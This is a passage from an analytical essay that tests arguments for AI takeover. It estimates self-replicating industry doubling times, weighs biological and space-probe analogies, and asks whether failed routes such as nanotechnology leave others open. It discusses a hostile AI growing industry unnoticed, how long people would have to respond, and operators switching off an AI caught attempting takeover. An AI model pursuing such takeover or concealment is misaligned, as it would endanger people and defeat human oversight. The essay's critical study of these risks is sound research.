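where 200 W is the sunlight, 0.25 the panel's efficiency, and 0.8 an allowance for dust, heat and wiring. At 40 watts, the panel repays its 4.08 megajoules in about 28 hours.

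Everything else costs far more energy than the panel. Cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line bring the payback time to 10.4 days. Then there are the factories. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over decades of output, but an industry that doubles within weeks can't wait that long. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

g = 1 / (10.4 + 154g),

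where the 154 stands for the energy tied up in factories. The solution is g ≈ 0.054, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the plants makes it 16 days. Binder's other designs, which vary the storage and the transmission distance, take between 9 and 23 days. With today's factories in place of his lighter ones, the 13 days become 32.

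These are the fastest speeds that the energy supply would allow. An economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential part, and Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might well be slower because they have much longer supply chains. By his figures, an automated economy using existing methods could double in about seven months, and even with free energy it would still take five and a half.

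So a superb solar farm wouldn't by itself give an AI an industry that doubles in weeks. A takeover argument needs an upper limit on how long the AI would take, and this calculation gives a lower limit. It also omits the time the AIs would need to develop the design. Nobody yet makes the film's solar cells on a large scale, and the catalyst in the batteries would need to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder allowed for decades of engineering advances without estimating how quickly AIs could make those advances.

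The same physics constrains nanotechnology. Binder argues that tiny machines which stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face the same limits, and would also take weeks to double. Machines that used sunlight on the spot might take only days. Yudkowsky and Soares describe replicators that double in an hour. At Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, 40 watts per square metre is enough to build only 1.4 grams of new machinery per square metre in an hour, so solar-powered replicators could double hourly only until they formed a layer roughly a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

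### What existing methods would allow

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes closer to what a takeover argument needs, because it relies on production methods that already work. Binder used US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. He assumed that robots and computers replaced the workers, then calculated how fast the whole system could copy itself.

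He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Labour is then so cheap that the growth rate depends mainly on how quickly factories and machines can make more factories and machines. If plants ran day and night, as in a wartime emergency, the economy could double in about ten and a half months. Poorer ores, the switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years. People would surely consume part of the output, which might lengthen it to 2.2 years.

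Binder calls this a conservative estimate for anyone who expects AI to improve technology too. It is conservative about production methods, but it assumes robots can do every job, including maintaining one another.

### Ten doublings

Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, and a millionfold expansion takes about twenty.

| Doubling time | Thousandfold expansion | Millionfold expansion |
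|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| 4 weeks | 40 weeks | 80 weeks |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2.2 years | 22 years | 44 years |

The difference between 40 weeks and ten years matters greatly to anyone hoping to notice a hostile AI and respond. Binder's work gives some support to both doubling times, but the shorter one comes only from his analysis of energy.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* described an earlier proposal for solar-powered desert robots that would make copies of themselves out of dirt, doubling every six months, and said that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. Ten years is twenty doublings, which turns a football field into about 5,600 square kilometres, slightly less than Delaware. But the robots would need only five or six more years to cover the continent. When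 growth is exponential, an estimate of size can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more while the corresponding error in time is fairly small, but an error in the doubling time affects every doubling.

The table also assumes a constant doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, expect it to shrink. In *The industrial explosion* they describe three stages. AIs would first direct human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, and nanotechnology would eventually take over from them. They estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year. This agrees with Binder's estimate but isn't independent support for it, because they thank him for suggesting one of their two methods, and that method uses US government data, as his does.

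Manufacturers usually get better at making a thing as they make more of it. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the robots' growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of their number. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the rate doubles after every three. Ten doublings then take

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years.

If the rate doubled after every doubling, they would take two years, and if it doubled after every five, seven and a half.

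This acceleration can't continue for long. With three doublings per step, even infinitely many doublings would take only six years in total, so the industry would be infinitely large by then. Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how fast the number of robots might be doubling by the time they used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The doubling time is a few days in their cautious version, a few hours in their middle version, and less than a second in their most aggressive one. That last result strongly suggests that these learning curves shouldn't be extended so far.

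### Flies, rats and acorns

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the top speed from how fast animals reproduce. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days. That is a doubling time of a little over a day. Rat populations take about six weeks to double. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer to use animals with brains, because machines that rebuild an economy would need to respond in complicated ways to what they sense.

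The flies prove that a complicated physical thing can copy itself in days, but not that a robot factory can. A laboratory fly eats food that somebody else has prepared, so the fair comparison is a factory that receives most of its parts ready-made. Flies also can't follow instructions, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. Denain and Ho call the analogy weak evidence on its own, since people can propose rival comparisons indefinitely.

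Davidson and Hadshar use the biological analogy to treat days or weeks as the fastest that robots could double. One commenter thought this should instead be the slowest rate, because evolution found something that works and a superintelligence could presumably improve on it, just as engineers built cars that are faster than cheetahs. That objection is fair if an engineer only has to make something that copies itself, but the machines must also make everything else in an industrial economy, which no animal does. Another commenter suggested breeding masses of small fly-like creatures and merging them, by something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots. This would combine the fast reproduction of flies with the usefulness of robots, but nobody knows how to do it.

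Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) also used examples from nature in *Eternity in six hours*, which examines why we see no aliens. They argued that a civilisation could fairly easily send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Epoch AI admires the paper and says it shows that humanity could launch such a project "within decades".

The estimate of decades depends on two of Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that they can automate any task they can perform. They expect self-copying machines and AI to become available "over the next few millennia". Once a civilisation has both, it can take planets apart for materials, and the size of a project is no longer much of an obstacle. A reader in the forum thread begun by tmazanec1 (2015), *Intergalactic colonization and the Fermi Paradox*, reports Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate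 for Mercury as 31 years from scratch. That figure covers construction but not the wait for the technology, which is what premise 3 concerns.

The estimate depends just as much on the choice of machine. The only detailed probe design that Armstrong and Sandberg cite, published by Freitas in 1980, weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. Ten doublings would take 5,000 years. They instead assume a 30-gram replicator, about 17 million times lighter, because an acorn can weigh one gram and still build a large solar-powered factory for making more acorns. They acknowledge that what people could plausibly reach is much harder to establish than what physics permits.

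The biologist Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that small copying errors would build up over generations until self-copying probes stopped working. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) answers that probes can preserve their instructions accurately enough to avoid this. The problem is less serious for industry on Earth, where a thousandfold expansion needs only about ten generations and inspectors can reject faulty machines.

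### The last few per cent

Marinko (2026) raises a more practical difficulty in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, which is about space probes and isn't a reply to Epoch AI's essay. He notes that a 1980 NASA study expected a self-copying factory to make about 90–96% of its own parts and import the rest. The missing parts are the hardest to make: computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Most wire insulation is plastic, which requires a petrochemical industry. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to be made in another furnace.

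An AI on Earth would have an easier time than a probe on an asteroid. It could use air, water, concentrated ores and furnaces that people have already built. But it would still need the difficult parts. If a factory makes a fraction c of each copy and the outside supply of everything else stays fixed, that supply can support at most

1 / (1 − c)

times as many copies as it could if the factory made nothing itself. At 96%, this is 25 times. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a factory that simply buys its complicated parts from the existing economy. An AI could do that too for as long as people were willing to sell, but it wouldn't be self-sufficient.

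Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the same arithmetic to answer people who think robots will never do every job. He argues that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, they could all move into that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth is only about 4.3 doublings, less than half the ten needed for a thousandfold increase, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

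Economists also disagree about this. Jones and Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* has "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and hold back total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, papers of this kind suggest that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically. These results are compatible because only the first concerns an economy in which some work stays slow. An AI that wanted its own industry could also ignore many of the weak links, since it would need miners and chipmakers but not doctors or babysitters.

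Raw materials look like a smaller problem. Binder's solar power system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power supply. The sea contains more iodine, and he thinks a different design could avoid caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the Earth's land with panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, which is less than a thousand times today's supply but would leave an AI starting from one small site plenty of room to grow.

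### Starting small, in plain sight

Doubling times apply only after the first complete set of machines exists. If that set takes T₀ to build, then

total time = T₀ + kτ,

where k is the number of doublings and τ is the time each one takes. With five years for the first set and ten doublings of four weeks each, the total is a little under six years, and most of the uncertainty is about T₀. This is Hanson's complaint about nanofactories again, although here the machines are far more familiar.

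In August, Binder estimated how industry would grow if human-level AI arrived today. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machine tools and construction workers. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. He expects overall production to take several years to double, even with investors eager to pay for it. An AI that had to acquire its equipment secretly would presumably take longer.

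It would also be hard to hide. Suppose the AI begins with one hectare of Binder's film, which yields about 400 kilowatts if we ignore losses. The film would need about 11 doublings to produce a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would then cover 25 square kilometres. Matching the world's present power supply would take another 14 doublings and an area about the size of Sweden. If people noticed the film at 25 square kilometres, they would have more than a year to respond before it reached that size at four weeks per doubling, or about seven months at 16 days.

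But people may see an industry without recognising it as a threat, especially if they own it. In Binder's account, companies and governments build the robot factories themselves because the profits are huge. He thinks regulation would slow this down but that stopping it everywhere would be very hard, since "someone would say yes". According to a forum post sharing Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, his analyses show that explosive industrial growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Governments could hesitate to shut down a robot industry they found suspicious while their rivals kept growing. If output doubled every year, a country that paused growth for two years would end up with a quarter of the output of an equal rival that didn't.

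## Whether another technology would serve if the named one fails

Most people who expect a superintelligence to take over would still expect it even if nanofactories were impossible and a robot industry grew slowly. They think an AI that couldn't use one technology would find another. The argument's third premise allows for this with the words "or something at least as powerful", and if T fails, the conclusion depends on the AI having such an alternative.

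### Falling back on another technology

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* states this step most clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it works out "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech, and then humanity just loses". They call this a guess and add that their book's argument doesn't depend on it, because they think humanity would lose even if no technology let an AI win at once.

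An AI without nanotechnology might find something equally powerful, or it might succeed with something weaker if nanotechnology would give it far more power than τ, the level that takeover requires. In both cases the AI would not be using Drexler's machines, so his calculations would no longer be evidence that it would succeed, and the takeover argument would need evidence of another kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the history of engineering that one success is enough, even if a thousand designs fail. Inventors of the seventeenth century and earlier drew countless flying machines that couldn't work, yet aeroplanes were possible. When a task is concrete, physics permits it and any method will do, someone often finds a way. They think sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than enthusiasts hoped, but have tended to be wrong that it would never come.

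This reasoning works well for Freitas's artificial red blood cell, because the strength of diamond doesn't depend on his pump design. But no similar calculation shows that physics permits some other technology as powerful as nanotechnology. The history of flight also took centuries, and the early failures did no harm to later inventors. An AI whose operators discover a failed attempt at takeover may not get another. (It could test many bad designs on its own computers without anyone noticing, so this applies only to failures that people can see.)

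### Chess players, pinballs and thermostats

Yudkowsky's chess example makes it seem natural that an AI could use another technology if the named one failed. If Kasparov's opponent blocks an attack on one side of the board, Kasparov finds another, and a weaker player can predict his win without foreseeing either attack. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that such a prediction assigns a high probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, but gives almost no information about which of them will occur.

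One reader objected that a predictable outcome doesn't require intelligence, since nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path but everyone knows gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom. Others replied that a barrier around the hole would stop the ball, because it can't roll uphill first to reach a lower point later. A planner can accept a setback to get around an obstacle, and the takeover argument requires an AI that does this.

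Another reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can predict exactly when the heating will come on. The reader argued that we can recognise such a system without seeing inside it, because the result stays the same while the actions vary. We trust Kasparov to win because he has a record of beating ordinary masters.

That test is useful, but an AI seeking control of the world has no such record to judge by. A thermostat that switches the heater on at the right times still fails on a night too cold for the heater to keep up at full power. To predict whether an agent will succeed, we need to know something about both its options and how cleverly it chooses among them.

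### A world without Drexler

In a forum debate about AI risk, one participant imagined a world in which a car had run over Drexler before he thought of nanotechnology. People there might list the ways an AI could attack and find only cyberwarfare. Since humans can do cyberwarfare too, they might conclude that AI was no great threat. They would be badly wrong if nanotechnology was possible, and listing the attacks they knew of would not have revealed the error.

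He compared them to programmers who try to secure a computer by patching each hole as it turns up. He thought it made more sense to look at what happened when a much more intelligent species appeared. A chimpanzee that listed the ways people might overpower chimpanzees would have missed nearly all the important ones.

The thought experiment shows that a list of known methods can't set an upper limit on an AI's power, and RAND's list of three has the same weakness. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing the inventions of the next hundred years. But the thought experiment works only because it assumes that nanotechnology is possible and that the list is therefore incomplete.

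We can just as easily imagine a world in which Moriarty's group never tried to work with diamond. People there would know all of Drexler's and Freitas's calculations but not how hard it is to repair a microscope tip on a diamond surface, so they would be too confident. Although options nobody has thought of can only increase what an AI could do, an option that looks sound can still fail because of an unforeseen obstacle. Ignorance about technology is therefore a reason to be less certain about both what an AI could do and what it couldn't.

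The comparison with chimpanzees avoids this problem because it is about something that happened. It is weaker evidence about speed, since people with roughly modern brains lived for more than a hundred thousand years before they had farms, and they built up their power over many generations.

### More probable and less vivid

"Nanotechnology or something at least as powerful" is more probable than nanotechnology alone, because it includes nanotechnology. If S stands for any other sufficient technology that the AI could reach, then

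P(T or S) = P(T) + P(S and not T) ≥ P(T).

The second term can be much larger than the first. The reader who gave titotal guesses of 50% for any very powerful nanofactory and 5% for a diamondoid one left about 45% for nanofactories made of something else.

A list of alternatives sounds like uncertainty, even though it is more likely to contain the truth than any single story on it. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a December 2008 essay, Yudkowsky quotes an observation that lawyers avoid telling a jury the defendant killed for money or from jealousy or over a blocked promotion. A detailed story is easier to picture, and so easier to believe, but each detail is one more thing that could be false.

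The complaint that nanotechnology is a burdensome detail is partly fair. Someone may find a description of bacteria made of diamond convincing, and then learn that it was only an example. The general claim is more probable than the example, but the reader may believe it for a reason that doesn't support it.

Yudkowsky suggests working through the details of an argument, then trying to compress it until it would fit on a T-shirt. He wouldn't find the slogan convincing by itself, but if the argument still works at that length, it probably doesn't need every detail to be true at once. "A much smarter AI would find a way to win" fits on a T-shirt, but its probability depends on what the possible ways of winning have in common.

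### Five routes

A commenter on the role of nanotechnology in AI arguments reasoned that there are perhaps a dozen technologies of this kind, so the chance of achieving at least one is "pretty high". An example with invented numbers shows when that conclusion follows.

Suppose there are five routes to takeover, and each has a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that at least one works is

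1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a single obstacle blocks all five. If the obstacle doesn't exist, each route has a 40% chance. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%.

If the routes all work or all fail together, the chance is 20%, the same as for one route.

| How the routes are related | At least one of 5 works | At least one of 20 works | One of the other 4 works if nanotechnology fails |
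|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 99% | 59% |
| 50% chance of a shared obstacle | 46% | 50% | 33% |
| All work or all fail | 20% | 20% | 0% |

When routes share an obstacle, adding more soon stops helping. If b is the chance that something blocks every route, the chance that at least one works is at most 1 − b, however many routes an AI has.

When the named technology fails, the relevant figures are in the last column. In the middle row, the failure of nanotechnology raises the chance that the shared obstacle exists from 50% to 62.5%, so the other routes become less likely to work too. How much less likely depends on why nanotechnology failed. If it failed because germanium tips pull carbon atoms off a diamond surface, we learn nothing about whether an AI could design a virus. If it failed because even a superintelligence needed decades of experiments, we should lower our estimates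 for most other inventions too.

A long list also doesn't help if every item on it is extremely improbable. In the same discussion, one participant wondered whether an AI might find a pattern of disk writes that turned an ordinary hard drive into a tool for building subatomic machines. He agreed that this was almost certainly impossible, but thought there might be a decent chance that at least one of many equally wild ideas would work. The materials scientist who had started the discussion replied that he wouldn't listen to a financial adviser who kept telling him he might win the lottery. A thousand ideas with a one-in-a-million chance each have a combined chance of at most one in a thousand.

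### What could block several routes at once

Slow experiments could delay several technologies at once. If an AI has to wait for laboratory results when it develops a nanofactory, it will probably have to wait when it develops new pathogens, weapons or robots. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they doubt that experiments would delay it much. At that speed, it could do 82 years' worth of thinking during a three-day wait. It could use that time to plan the next experiment very carefully, but it still wouldn't know the result of the current one. If Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate the delay from experiments, they probably do so for several of these technologies.

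An AI that hacked computers or manipulated people could see results in seconds or days, so slow laboratory work would hardly affect it. But it would still depend on people to supply its chips, spare parts and electricity. Neither obstacle blocks every suggested route, but most routes face at least one.

The routes also interfere with one another. An AI with secret access to one laboratory can't develop both nanotechnology and a virus there at full speed, so each of the five 20% chances may hold only if the AI gives up the other four routes. If its operators catch it attempting any of them, they may switch it off, which would end all five.

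Hanson described another possible shared obstacle in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps using its tools to make better tools until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating any industry.

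Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas, or even a trip through time to see modern software, would have saved the plan. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If that is true of every powerful technology, an AI can't avoid the problem by choosing a different one.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't feed back into his team's abilities strongly enough. He focused mainly on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. An AI that rewrites itself would have much faster feedback than an engineer using Engelbart's tools. If it could also run millions of copies of itself, it could supply its own community of builders. Hanson's obstacle would then remain only for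 insights that come from using a tool in the physical world, which brings the argument back to experiments.

The five routes are closer to five examples of one reason to expect takeover than to five separate reasons, because the chance of each depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments, equipment and helpers. The more of these someone believes it can replace, the better the chance they will give every route. Two people who disagree about this can therefore go through the same list of technologies and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

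### Can anything count against it?

A single working route would prove the claim that some route exists, but critics can't refute it by showing that particular routes fail, however many they rule out. A critic who spends months showing that diamondoid bacteria won't work can still be told that the AI would use something else.

In the debate about the world without Drexler, one participant objected that this reasoning would let people dismiss any evidence against them. If an AI that can't use nanotechnology might always use something unheard of instead, he asked, was that something magic? He said one could worry about hidden aliens on the same grounds. The other replied that people have reasons to expect advanced AI, such as progress in computing and brain science, and no comparable reasons to expect aliens soon. That is a good answer about whether advanced AI will exist, but it doesn't help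 establish what such an AI could do.

He was more persuasive when he said what would change his mind. He would count it as evidence against his view if someone showed that greater intelligence would give an AI no advantage in many of the proposed methods, and he couldn't then think of any method where it would. He thought intelligence did give an advantage in the methods discussed so far, because nanotechnology, disease and cyberwarfare are all technological arms races, in which intelligence helps a great deal.

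Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance of working, and critics refute four. If the routes are independent, the fifth still has a 20% chance. But if there was a 50% chance of a shared obstacle, the four failures make that obstacle much more likely, and the fifth route's chance falls to about 5%. Refuting examples therefore counts against the general claim, unless its defenders claim that the routes are independent. A defender who adds a new route after each refutation without lowering the overall estimate is making the mistake that the critics complain about.

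The claim could also fail outright. In the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a reader called Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 from him and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Unknown suggested that a week would be long enough to tell. The bet covers the AI's motives as well as its abilities, but it shows that Yudkowsky's view rules out some outcomes. However, the only test it offers is to build the superintelligence.

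Critics would like predictions that people can check sooner. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that their own critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. One reader of the essay's forum copy objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is reasonable, since nobody can run a trial of human extinction, but researchers can test many of the disputed steps without one. Long before anyone builds a superintelligence, they can measure how many rounds of experiments an AI needs to develop something new, or whether it finds another way to finish a harmless task after they block its first plan. The results would be evidence about whether an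 AI could turn to another technology if the first one failed.

### Does it assume what it should prove?

People who doubt that intelligence would be enough for takeover get no new reason to believe it from the claim that a superintelligence would find another technology. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, makes a similar criticism, describing the book's case as a chain of thought experiments and "unexamined premises".

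The blogger XiXiDu made the charge of circularity more carefully in *The Futility of Intelligence*. He took a sentence in which an AI uses superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so takes over the world, and deleted the words about intelligence. He thought the sentence lost no meaning. He thought the same when he replaced "intelligence" with "magic" in other sentences. He argued that the word doesn't explain any particular success, because it would explain every possible success equally well.

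One reader replied that "the cheetah won because it was fast" is a real explanation, even though it doesn't describe every muscle or nerve, because it rules out other causes, such as a head start or rivals that weren't trying. Similarly, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons.

But we can time a cheetah without watching it race. Another reader asked how anyone could tell a brilliant general from a lucky one. If four battles are evenly matched, about one in 16 ordinary generals will win all four by chance. The first reader replied that if skill and luck were equally likely initially, four wins would make skill about 93% likely (94%, if a skilled general always wins). The answer depends heavily on that starting assumption. If only one general in 100 has the skill, four wins raise the chance to 14%.

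The argument about AI is circular only if the sole evidence of an AI's superiority is the takeover it is supposed to achieve. AlphaFold 2 provides other evidence, because it was observed to find patterns in protein data that people had missed. According to the doubting reader, a believer in superintelligence has to claim that the world contains many more such patterns, which people overlook for ordinary reasons such as short lives and a memory that holds about seven things at once. That claim is substantive, and each new discovery by an AI makes it a little more credible.

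The same reader doubted that ability carries over from one field to another, since a fund manager who does well in one kind of market may do badly in the next. The reply was that people beat dogs at chess, and would beat them at submarine warfare, although humans never evolved a special faculty for either. General ability clearly exists when the gap is that large, so an AI far above people would probably be better at most of the things a takeover requires. That does not settle how much control this would give the AI. In the debate about Drexler, the defender of AI risk pointed out that the armies of 2000 could easily have crushed those of 1800. He attributed this to 200 years of accumulated knowledge, with no increase in intelligence. Those 200 years also produced the mines, factories and test ranges that the later armies needed.

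### Choosing an example

If any sufficient technology will do, people making the argument can choose which one to talk about, and they disagree about which to choose.

The materials scientist who compared unlikely technologies to lottery tickets was already convinced that an AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and planning better than its opponents. He objected to nanotechnology because it made him doubt the people who mentioned it. Seeing difficult physics treated as easy, he wrote, "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". He would have dismissed all these writers if he had come across the step from smart computers to tiny robots before he had other reasons to trust them. Another forum user had seen several sceptics give Yudkowsky's "leaps of faith about nanotech" as a main reason for rejecting the whole case.

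Yudkowsky answered the materials scientist by pointing to *Nanosystems*. He also objected to people calling a claim unsupported and then, when told it has a great deal of support, saying that mentioning it is bad publicity anyway. He wanted the critic to admit the first mistake before making the second complaint. The critic didn't accept that he had made a mistake. He regarded Drexler's work as controversial and thought that controversial examples distract people from the point.

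Yudkowsky's worry about films in which the heroes defeat the virus applies to any milder example, because people may treat the example as the whole problem. After hearing about an engineered disease, they might decide that watching for biological threats is enough. This repeats the programmers' mistake of patching one hole, and it is a danger if the example was meant only as a lower bound. A technology with no obvious defence doesn't encourage this mistake.

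Others thought this drawback was too serious. The participant who suggested that an AI could control access to a medicine had tried that scenario on fewer than ten people, and it seemed to convince them more than nanotechnology did. Another proposed offering several scenarios at once, so that nobody would fixate on one. That fits the argument best, since the claim is about a set of options, though it may also sound the least confident.

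Nobody in these discussions had better evidence than personal experience. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes something similar in a wider dispute between MIRI and people who prefer a moderate tone. Both sides say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

Whether nanotechnology is only an example matters in practice. One forum reader had always taken it as a stand-in for whatever a powerful AI might invent, and was surprised to find people discussing a real plan in which humans would use a limited AI to build nanotechnology and prevent disaster. He asked how anyone could be confident that the technology was possible. Yudkowsky replied that physics, existing organisms and Drexler's design work justify high confidence in machines that are to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds.

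A warning about AI can still be true if nanotechnology fails, because any other sufficient technology would make it true. A rescue plan that relies on nanotechnology can't switch to another technology as easily, because the people carrying it out would have to know which one to ask for, and a limited AI would have to be able to build it safely.
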